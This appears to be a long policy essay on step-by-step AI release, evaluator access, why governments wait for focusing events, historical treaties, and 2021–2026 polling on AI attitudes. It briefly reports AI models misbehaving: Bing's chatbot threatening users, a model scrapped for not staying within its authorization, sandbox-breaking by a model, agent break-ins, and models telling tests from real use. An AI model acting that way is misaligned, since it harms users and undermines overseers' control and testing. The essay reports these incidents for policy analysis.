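Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2023 for making AI capabilities visible even if that led to more investment. He defended publishing the tasks that testers set for existing models, especially agents built from language models, along with the results and descriptions of where the systems did well or badly. Publishing this information does not require releasing a new model.

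He argued that developers who underestimate their systems will spend too little on precautions such as security against theft, and may wrongly believe that a model can't tell a test from real use. Dangerous capabilities seemed to him a major driver of government action, so information about them would be extremely important for policy unless an alarming accident came first. Wider knowledge of what the systems can do also makes it harder to defend a reckless plan by claiming that they are weak.

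He accepted that publication attracts money but expected this effect to be small. The people racing to build larger models already had a good sense of what those models could do, so published results would mostly inform outsiders. Developers were also spending so much already that further enthusiasm would bring diminishing returns. He guessed that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI development, though he called this a wild guess.

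Christiano also thought that some of the lost time comes back. If developers improve agents now, they use up easy gains that a later wave of investment would have taken all at once. He guessed that for each day by which better agents speed up progress, about half a day comes back later, and he regarded anything from zero to 0.9 of a day as reasonable. Suppose a release brings both visibility and progress forward by one year, and a share *c* of that year comes back before the dangerous system arrives. Then *g* is 1 and *s* is 1 − *c*. With the invented rates, readiness rises if *c* is more than about 0.1. Christiano's central guess of 0.5 is well above that, but it was for agents, and a popular product might well attract much more investment than a technical report does.

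He also believed that time was becoming more valuable. He thought one extra day for policy work in 2023 was far better than two extra days a few years earlier, because governments respond to what AI systems can do. He rejected the objection that most useful policy research comes from a few committed people who would work on AI anyway, because the amount and quality of such research had grown. But the growing value of time also led him to think that speeding up AI progress was probably harmful on balance. Society was by then investing much more in understanding AI, so losing a year would do more harm than it would have in 2012.

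His argument gives critics of rapid release an alternative. If demonstrations and published tests gave the society in the table half of full visibility (V = 0.5) two years early, without bringing the dangerous system closer, it would end at 0.52, slightly better than the 0.53 it reached through a release with *g* = 2 and *s* = 1. At a quarter of full visibility it would end at 0.57, worse than the release. One objection is that published tests reach few people. They may be enough for regulators, but a school deciding how to examine its pupils probably needs teachers who have used the product.

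Published scores can also encourage competition. A reader of Christiano's argument worried that companies would try to outdo one another on the tests and suggested reporting only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The testing team replied that it had published only how many agents completed each task, which also made it harder to compare models.

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organizations examine unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreement but noted that it fell short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access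 as employees. Governments could use reports like these to learn how a model behaves months before the public can use it.

### Habituation

Step-by-step release might also make people less responsive. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, people may get used to each change and never decide to act. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023, and Alexander recalled that everyone laughed it off because nobody came to harm. The later treatment of GPT-2 may be another instance, since people came to see the original caution as excessive after its release did no visible damage. Mowshowitz warned that if people wait to observe the effects of rapidly growing capabilities before they respond, they will respond too late.

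In the model, habituation would reduce *b* while leaving the systems fully visible. In the example with *g* = 2 and *s* = 1, release improves readiness only if *b* stays above about 0.13, so a fall of just 30 percent from 0.18 would cancel the whole gain.

Alexander described a reply to this worry as the fire alarm argument. At some point a stronger system will do something frightening enough to unite people, and it's better for that to happen years before the most dangerous systems arrive than months before. The argument depends on an alarming event that does limited harm, since smooth progress alone may not mobilize anyone. Mowshowitz agreed that releasing models was helpful on balance in 2025, with proper precautions, but thought iterative deployment worthwhile only if developers also used it to decide when to stop. A stopping rule written in advance would help against habituation, because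 a company could not so easily get used to passing its own limits.

### Release policies in late 2026

By November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing models in steps, but they no longer gave everyone the same access. Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) had said in September that Fable is open to all, while Mythos, whose safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is open only to approved users. In NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says it can offer Fable to everyone because of the model's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When Fable blocks a request in these fields, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking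 behavior* (2026).

Anthropic also says it has slowed down but not stopped. Dianne Penn, who leads research product management there, told reporters that "pacing is not like pausing" and that the company had tested the new models for longer and in new ways. She said the US government and outside evaluators had reviewed them before launch, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The models came out about ten weeks after the previous versions.

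OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. On 5 November it began offering GPT-6 Cyber, which specializes in finding software vulnerabilities and working out how attackers could use them. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only a few customers vetted by OpenAI could use it at first, and that the company planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers of its program for authorized security work. In 2025, OpenAI had foreseen restricted releases of this kind. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not stay within its authorization reliably enough, and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later.

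The following day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out three stages: research, use by its own employees, and release to others. A model must pass a safety review before the next stage. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases, and that it will pause training or hold back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

Under these policies, the public can see how capable the newest general models are, but only selected organizations can use their most dangerous abilities. OpenAI's 2023 argument had not separated the two. The restriction gives the people who repair software some time to prepare before attackers have the same tools, which partly answers the complaint that release puts harmful abilities into everyone's hands. But most people will learn about those abilities from news reports rather than from their own experience.

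Neither policy amounts to the waiting that Alexander described. Both companies' reasons for delay concern how a model behaves and how well its safeguards work, which they can test themselves or with a few outside specialists. A company cannot test in the same way whether courts, schools and banks have adapted to its previous model. Commercial pressure also remains strong, since both November launches came shortly before Anthropic's planned initial public offering.

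## Why governments tend to wait for an event

The case for releasing AI step by step depends on governments responding to what they can see. Scholars were studying how problems get official attention long before chatbots existed, and five of their theories help explain why governments often act late. The theories differ on how useful early preparation is. Most describe American domestic politics, so they may fit the United States better than the European Union or China.

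### How attention rises and fades

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that the American public rarely keeps its attention on a domestic problem for long, even if the problem is serious and nobody has solved it. He described an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages, which almost always come in this order:

1. A bad situation exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public hardly notices.
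2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which also feels confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly.
3. People realize that a solution would be expensive and that large groups, often including themselves, would have to give something up.
4. People become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another problem takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though on average more than before its discovery.

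Before November 2022, AI risk was roughly in the theory's first stage. The theory predicts that a dramatic AI event will bring alarm and hasty promises, and that interest will fall once people see what services, profits or jobs they would lose under controls.

Downs expected only some problems to follow the cycle. These usually hurt a minority, often less than 15 percent of the population, and arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They are also unexciting, or have become so. AI fits much of this description, since chatbots have seriously harmed few of their users, while many people find them useful and very large companies profit from them. But new models keep making news, so AI may hold the public's attention longer than poverty or pollution did.

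Downs thought that the institutions governments create at the height of concern almost always survive after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, an agency central to the American War on Poverty, which still existed when he wrote. It lasted only a few more years. The Nixon administration began to dismantle it in 1973, and its smaller successor closed in 1981, although some of its programs, such as Head Start, continued elsewhere. In the readiness model's terms, institutions do decay, though probably more slowly than public attention.

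Later research supports part of Downs's theory. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) reports that government organizational activity peaks while public concern is highest or just afterwards, which fits the descriptive claim that officials act when a problem is prominent. Opinion polls fit the theory less well. A review of a decade of environmental polling in Resources, a magazine from the research institute Resources for the Future, found that few people still named pollution among the biggest problems, yet support for environmental protection had lasted. Public attention to a problem can therefore collapse while opinions barely change, so a government that waits for attention may be ignoring something most voters already want.

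### Policy windows and ready proposals

Attention alone doesn't produce a law. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent streams, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes as follows:

- In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something that policymakers should address, perhaps because of a major event.
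- In the policy stream, experts develop and compare proposals. The strongest are thoroughly worked out, technically feasible and easy to implement.
- The politics stream consists of elections and other political events that make action easier or harder.

When a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics come together, a policy window opens, and the proposal has a much better chance of becoming law. Windows stay open only briefly, according to the Maricopa Community Colleges textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*. The Commons Library, which collects resources for campaigners, lists reasons they close: the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or nobody settles on a single proposal.

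Kingdon's theory supports the descriptive claim, because it explains why a law that experts have wanted for years may pass only after an event. But it undercuts the counterfactual claim. Attention often moves on before anyone can draft a solution from nothing, so somebody usually needs to have a proposal ready before the event, such as a new AI system that alarms legislators. Years of drafting can therefore determine whether attention leads to anything, even if nothing passes during those years. In the readiness model, this early work multiplies *b*, the extra rate of preparation once people can see the systems.

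A few good proposals may be enough, but a ready proposal can be the wrong one. Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of organizations, in which problems and solutions move around separately and are paired partly by chance. After an AI accident, ministers might adopt whatever plan was ready, such as subsidies for domestic chip factories, even if it did nothing to prevent another accident.

Kingdon thought that most problems need a push before officials notice them, such as a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland considered this too broad. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and officials at almost the same time. ChatGPT's release met most of these conditions,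 but a confidential briefing about an unreleased model would fail the last one because the public would not learn of it.

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of these focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. Some also led interest groups to mobilize. Some groups tried to expand the issue, while others tried to contain it. After an AI accident, safety campaigners would probably present it as a sign of worse to come, while the developer would probably describe it as a fault it had already fixed. The outcome depends partly on which groups already exist in the field. Birkland (2018) also cautions against assuming that an event makes the real problem clear and so speeds up a policy that addresses it.

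### Bursts of change and the difficulty of late control

In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why a government can ignore a subject for years and then transform its policy quickly. During stable periods in American policymaking, specialists handle a subject with little public attention, and policy changes little from year to year. Each push for change meets resistance that cancels it, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature. Occasionally a change attracts supporters who push for more, which attracts more supporters, and policy changes dramatically. For example, Congress did not create Medicare, the 1965 health insurance program for older Americans, through a series of small adjustments.

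For AI, the theory predicts long inaction followed by a burst of new policy, rather than government action that grows steadily with the systems' capabilities. If the theory is right, the quality of early work also matters more, because the rules legislators write during a burst may last through the next stable period and could help or do harm for decades.

The British historian of science David Collingridge was less hopeful about early work. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can still change the technology, and that both are rarely true at once. Evgeny Morozov quotes his summary in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*,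 this happens because new technologies are still changing form, and their effects become evident only as people build them, deploy them at scale and fit them into social and economic life.

Collingridge's argument supports the counterfactual claim more than the other four theories do, since lawmakers who don't know what a technology will do can't write detailed rules for it. But the argument is also a reason not to rely on the visible years, because it implies that *b* falls as a technology spreads, whereas the readiness model keeps *b* constant.

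OpenAI argues for releasing weak systems early as a way to escape this dilemma, by learning about the effects while change is still easy. Collingridge himself advised favoring decisions that people can correct if they turn out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, connect his work with incrementalism, the practice of moving in small steps and adjusting after each. Offering a model through a company's own servers fits Collingridge's advice better than publishing its weights, because the company can still withdraw the model.

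### When a warning has led to a treaty

People who worry about AI often hope for a warning shot, an event that reveals a danger clearly while the harm is still limited. Other technologies and diseases have produced alarming events, some far too destructive to count as warning shots, and the results have varied widely.

| Event | What existed beforehand | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and voluntary safety codes | Voluntary safety reviews, no treaty |
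| Ozone hole, 1985 | A framework convention and a UN body to run negotiations | The Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The IAEA, with Soviet and Western members | Two binding conventions within five months |
| SARS, 2003 | The World Health Organization (WHO) and its regulations | Stronger regulations, 2005 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | The IAEA and the conventions from 1986 | A non-binding action plan |
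| COVID-19, from 2020 | The WHO and the regulations from 2005 | A pandemic agreement, 2025, without the United States |

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. American regulators reformed operator training and emergency planning. Other governments studied the accident and improved their own practices, but they had little reason to negotiate a treaty, because no harm had crossed a border and the United States could correct the failures itself.

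Fallout from Chernobyl spread across Europe, and Swedish workers detected it before Moscow admitted the accident. Governments soon agreed on conventions that required countries to report such accidents and provided for assistance afterward. They could act quickly because the IAEA already existed. Founded in 1957, it had nuclear experts whom both Cold War blocs trusted and staff who could draft a treaty. Without it, governments would first have had to agree on who should convene them. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which was much more complicated, took nine years to negotiate.

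The smaller accident also helped the response to the larger one. In December 1979, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and compare their safety records. After Chernobyl, plant operators around the world used it as the model for an international association. If AI follows the same pattern, a minor incident could be useful even if it leads to no treaty, provided that somebody builds an institution that others can later copy.

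Preparation took longer in the ozone case. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers resisted regulation for years, but governments signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the hole over Antarctica. DuPont, a major CFC producer, supported controls once it expected to profit from substitutes. The Reagan administration, which generally opposed regulation, backed a strong treaty. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, and countries have since phased out about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

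Five conditions seem to make it more likely that an event will lead to a treaty:

- an existing body with technical expertise that governments trust to convene them;
- a clear cause;
- harm that crosses borders;
- national interests that point in roughly the same direction;
- a solution that governments can adopt quickly.

Governments can prepare the institution and the solution in advance, but they can't ensure that the cause will be clear. The cause of an AI accident might well be unclear, because investigators could blame the model, the company that deployed it or a person who misused it. The list is only a rough guide, because it comes from a few famous cases judged in hindsight. Fukushima fits it, since most of the harm stayed in Japan, but COVID-19 fits it less well.

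Governments had warnings before COVID-19. After SARS, they strengthened their reporting duties, but the 2014 Ebola outbreak led only to calls for better coordination, not to a new binding agreement. COVID-19 then killed millions of people and reached nearly every country. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and needed more than three years to finish it, even though the WHO already existed. The agreement gives the WHO no direct power to enforce it, and it left the terms for sharing dangerous pathogens unsettled.

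People never agreed on whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, which was one obstacle to preparation because they could not agree on what to prevent. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes the pandemic as a massive focusing event accompanied by a flood of misinformation and political polarization. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, does consider the world better prepared in some critical ways. But these are small improvements after a disaster of that size, which suggests that the severity of an event is a poor predictor of the response.

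### Agreements reached before a disaster

Governments have sometimes acted without waiting for a disaster. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, banning military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon.

These cases are much weaker evidence that governments prepare for what they can't see. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite ten years before the Outer Space Treaty, and several countries already had stations in Antarctica by 1959. The IAEA was founded twelve years after Hiroshima, and CFCs were in wide use when scientists first suspected them. The cases show what preparation can achieve after a technology arrives and before its worst accident. They support early work on AI now that people can see it, but we can learn little from them about the value of preparing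 before ChatGPT.

The Council of Europe's convention on human rights and biomedicine is a better test. It opened for signature in 1997, and since December 1999 it has barred the countries that ratified it from allowing heritable changes to the human genome. It was written about fifteen years before scientists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool that made such changes practical, but it still applies because it bans the result, whatever the method. It binds only the countries that ratified it, however, and some Council members, including the United Kingdom and Germany, never did. China had not joined either, and a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) recounts that scientists had broadly agreed it was too early for anyone to do this, but no binding rule stopped him. China made the practice a crime only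 afterwards.

Even a visible danger and a ready plan may not be enough. In 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control with inspections. The Soviet Union rejected its conditions and had its own bomb by 1949. In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem and a proposal, but the politics stream was missing, and more years of drafting would probably not have changed that.

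### Demonstrations and disasters

A demonstration of capability can attract as much attention as an accident, but it may push governments in a different direction. The engineer Vannevar Bush had recommended that Congress give a new national science foundation $33.5 million at the start, but the foundation received $3.5 million in its first full year. By 1957 most Americans were vaguely aware that Soviet science was advancing, but it had made little impression on them. In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Within a year Congress had passed a large education funding law, and by 1959 the foundation's budget was triple its level before Sputnik.

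The response to Sputnik relied partly on an institution that already existed, as Kingdon would expect. But Sputnik had hurt nobody, and Americans mainly concluded that a rival had pulled ahead, so they tried to go faster. An impressive AI model could likewise lead ministers to spend more on developing AI, which would bring a dangerous system closer without making society readier for it. This possibility is a problem for both defenders and critics of the counterfactual claim.

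A harmful event makes a stronger case for restraint than a harmless one because it has victims and often a culprit. But AI may do many kinds of harm that alarm different people. A parent might worry about a chatbot that encourages self-harm, a bank about fraud and a general about cyberattacks. Sputnik heightened one fear that most Americans already had, whereas a series of unrelated AI incidents might leave people confused about what they want the government to do.

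### Whether to wait for a warning shot

George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center argues that governments should not wait until the danger from AI is undeniable. Institutions often fail to recognize something unfamiliar. In the late eighteenth century the French Academy of Sciences insisted that stones could not fall from the sky, and changed its mind only after the evidence for meteorites was overwhelming. Governments similarly lost much of February 2020 while COVID-19 was spreading. Recognizing a danger may not be enough either. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed even though the danger of nuclear weapons was clear, and a scientist created gene-edited babies in 2018 despite widely known risks. The center recommends setting up monitoring systems, adversarial testing of models, and containment plans before the first serious failure.

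One of its examples, the Morris worm, could equally support the opposite conclusion. In 1988 a graduate student accidentally released this self-copying program, which disabled about a tenth of the early internet within a day. No agency had been watching for anything of the kind. The US government responded by setting up the first Computer Emergency Response Team, which helps others deal with attacks, and many countries later copied the idea. A small, early shock improved preparation while doing modest damage, which is what people hope an AI warning shot would do.

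In October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, Nate Soares posted *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, which doubted that an AI accident would prompt much change. The discussion below the post was largely about COVID-19. The pandemic had not led governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, so an AI accident seemed unlikely to make them restrain a far more valuable technology. This evidence became slightly weaker in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. But the order came more than five years after the pandemic began, and a later president can revoke it.

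Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, said the best counterargument he had heard was that COVID-19 is a single example and that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. Another commenter, Mau, suggested that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had probably been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. LawrenceC agreed, but noted that both superpowers had wanted to slow the spread and could put pressure on smaller states. Kaj Sotala recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had once concluded that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Sotala was working from memory, but two of his examples, chemical weapons and CFCs, fit reasonably well. Advanced AI clearly does not, since many governments and companies want it.

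Some safety researchers hope that AI companies will respond instead. Evan Hubinger thought a warning shot might change the behavior of companies already sensitive to the risk, and Rohin Shah expected it to bring more work on alignment. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot at less than 10 percent. If one came, he thought there was an 80 percent chance that people would shift substantial resources to safety, and if they did, a 70 percent chance that this would be enough. Multiplying his figures gives a less than 6 percent chance that all three happen. Oliver Habryka offered to bet against the 80 percent estimate.

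Eli Lifland, another forecaster, asked how likely warning shots were to save a world that was otherwise heading for catastrophe. He made four quick guesses:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one warning shot happens | 75% |
| People concerned about AI risk have a good plan for responding | 50% |
| They have enough influence to get the plan carried out | 35% |
| The plan makes the difference between catastrophe and a good future | 5% |

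The product is about 0.66 percent. Larsen and Lifland disagreed sharply about the chance of a warning shot, partly because Lifland thought an event could be useful even if it misrepresented the danger, as long as it scared people and somebody had a plan. His estimate also suggests roughly how much groundwork could help. If a good plan and enough influence were both certain, the result would rise to 3.75 percent, almost six times as high.

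## What the public knows and fears about AI, 2021 to 2026

Pollsters have asked Americans how they feel about AI every year since 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. Their results show when public concern rose. It is harder to tell whether people understand AI any better, because pollsters have mostly asked what people feel and do, not what they know.

### A single jump in concern

Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results so far, in percent:

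| Survey | More concerned | Both equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

The 2021 question described AI as programs that learn human tasks such as recognizing speech, so its result is only roughly comparable with the others. The December 2022 survey began twelve days after ChatGPT's release, when few people can have known the chatbot well, so it approximates opinion before the release. Concern then rose by 14 points in under eight months. The differences since then are about the size of the sampling error, which was plus or minus 1.8 points for the 3,488 adults in the 2026 survey.

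Public concern about AI evidently doesn't rise each time AI becomes more capable. It stayed level for three years while companies moved from chatbots to agents. It hasn't faded either, much as support for environmental protection outlasted public attention to pollution. The latest survey came just before the agent break-ins that became public in July 2026, so it can't show whether they changed public concern.

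ChatGPT probably wasn't the only cause of the jump. In the same months Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, OpenAI released GPT-4, and hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reviews earlier research, describes a study of newspaper headlines that found coverage of AI increased and became more negative after ChatGPT's launch, especially in the regional press.

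Many people must have learned to worry about AI from the news rather than from using a chatbot. By the summer of 2024, only 33 percent of American adults had ever used one, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). A year earlier, 52 percent were mainly concerned about AI, so at least 19 percent of adults were concerned without ever having tried a chatbot. They had none of the personal experience that OpenAI's case for gradual release relies on. Concern also varied between countries with access to the same products. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that it is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States.

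### Slower changes in other polls

Several other pollsters began their series after ChatGPT's release, so they can't confirm the jump, but they found a later, more gradual change. In Gallup's polling with Bentley University, Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years, but the share who think AI does more harm than good then rose from 31 percent in 2025 to nearly 40 percent in 2026, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Gallup (2026) found the largest increase among adults under 30. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked a similar question about people's daily lives, and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* gives the share of registered voters who are extremely or very worried about AI.

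| Pollster | View | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, ages 18–29 | AI does more harm than good | 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 | 47% in 2026 |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March 2026 |
| Fox News | Extremely or very worried about AI | 56% in late 2023 | 63% in December 2025 |
| Pew Research Center | AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% in August 2024 | 71% in June 2026 |

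These increases are compatible with Pew's flat trend. Pew asks whether concern or excitement is stronger, so someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 cannot report having become more worried since. Fox asks how worried people are, so it can detect that change. Concern also seems to have become more specific, since expectations of job losses rose while the overall balance of concern and excitement stayed flat.

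In Quinnipiac's polling, the share of people who expected harm from AI rose by 11 points in a year, but the share who said that AI currently affects their daily lives a lot stayed at 21 percent. The share who said it doesn't affect them at all rose slightly, from 14 to 17 percent. Some of the rise in expected harm came from people making up their minds, because the share without an opinion on harm fell from 18 to 11 percent. Direct experience of AI doesn't obviously explain the rest.

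Comparing different pollsters' questions can easily suggest a trend that isn't there. In 2023, 49 percent of Americans in Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* said AI development was too fast. In October 2026, 64 percent said so in an AP-NORC poll described in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Among people who gave an opinion, the gap is smaller, at about 60 and 65 percent, because 19 percent of the earlier sample said they were uncertain while almost everyone in the later one gave an answer. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* raises a deeper problem, which is that the meaning of "AI" shifts. People answering Pew may have been thinking of voice assistants in 2021 and of chatbots or data centers in 2026, so 52 percent need not reflect the same worry each time.

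### Awareness, use and understanding

In June 2025, 95 percent of the 5,023 adults in a Pew survey had heard at least a little about AI, according to notes on the survey at jc-aiwiki, so basic awareness can hardly rise further.

The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in February 2026, and about a quarter use them every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew changed the question between the two surveys, so the size of the increase is approximate. Despite this growth, only 16 percent of adults in the 2026 survey expected AI to be good for society, while 40 percent expected it to be bad.

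Visible AI systems should improve the accuracy of public understanding more than anything else, but the evidence on this is the thinnest. None of the repeated questions above has a right answer, so they don't test understanding directly, but two poll results come close. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, from March 2026, 60 percent of voters were confident they could tell when something was AI-generated, the same as in June 2025. The generators improved in that time, so either people improved equally fast or some now overestimate their ability. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 51 percent said AI was developing faster than they had expected and only 8 percent said slower, so about half were still underestimating its pace, by their own account, after more than three years of public chatbots.

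### What happens when people are shown what AI can do

Experiments can test more directly whether seeing AI changes minds. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different dates for the arrival of human-level AI, ranging from 2026 to 2060. The survey took place in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. An early date made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. It had little effect on when they expected job losses or on their support for government help such as retraining, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

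Concrete examples had more effect on policy views. In two experiments in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people told about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use, and to put safety ahead of innovation. Even without that information, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats supported a ban.

*Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024) comes closest to testing how a demonstration of AI changes people's views. Participants judged answers from public debates without knowing that an AI had written some of them, and gave their views on AI. The researchers then told them about the AI's role and asked for their views again. At first, most participants said they were familiar with AI, and they split about evenly between supporting regulation, opposing it and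 being undecided. Those who changed their answers tended to realize that they knew less about AI than they had thought. They saw a greater need for regulation, but they also became more favorable to using AI in debates. OpenAI hoped gradual release would produce this kind of learning, though these results describe only the participants who changed their minds.

Vivid examples can also draw attention to the present. University of Zurich researchers gave more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI's dangers, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. Accounts of future catastrophe raised concern, but participants still worried more about job losses, bias and disinformation.

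These results give some support to the idea that people respond more to what they can see than to forecasts. But they are reactions within a survey and may not last. A person who wants to ban AI after reading about a faked campaign video has not necessarily learned how AI works. A better test would give a random half of a large sample regular access to a new system and quiz both halves months later on what the system can and can't do.

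Comparing users with non-users is a poor way to tell whether using AI changes people's views of it. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) found in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* that experience with a language model was among the factors associated with Americans' concern about AI. That may be because using chatbots changes how much people worry or, just as easily, because worried people avoid chatbots. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the same limitation. Support for regulation was strong overall in the seven countries it covered and stronger among people who knew more about AI. That would be encouraging if the knowledge caused the support, but the comparison can't show that it did.

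### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Concern puts pressure on politicians only if the issue is salient, meaning prominent enough to affect how people vote. In May 2026, 77 percent of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). AI looked much less important when pollsters compared it with other issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 percent called AI very important to their vote, placing it eleventh of sixteen issues, compared with 84 percent for the economy. About 4 in 10 voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, while about 8 in 10 said the same of the cost of living, according to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus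 on costs and Iran*.

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and 56 percent of voters in exit polls called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) concluded in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. Lawmakers promised investigations and bills within weeks.

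There are reasons to discount the 56 percent. Voters could name as many factors as they liked, and nearly 9 in 10 named the cost of living, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) gives early CNN figures for voters' single most important issue: 39 percent chose the economy, 32 percent democracy and 14 percent immigration. Three other issues took the rest, so AI was apparently not among the choices.

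It's also unclear what question voters thought they were answering. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes the factor as "AI and data centers", CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) as "AI data centers", and Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* as data centers alone. A voter angry about a building site and a voter afraid of superintelligence could both have said yes. The reports don't confirm one another, because a single firm, SSRS, conducted the exit poll for a group of news organizations that included the major television networks.

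### Electricity, land and AI

The local ballot measures are a clearer guide to what voters wanted. On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings before the approval of large industrial projects. Other trackers count slightly differently.

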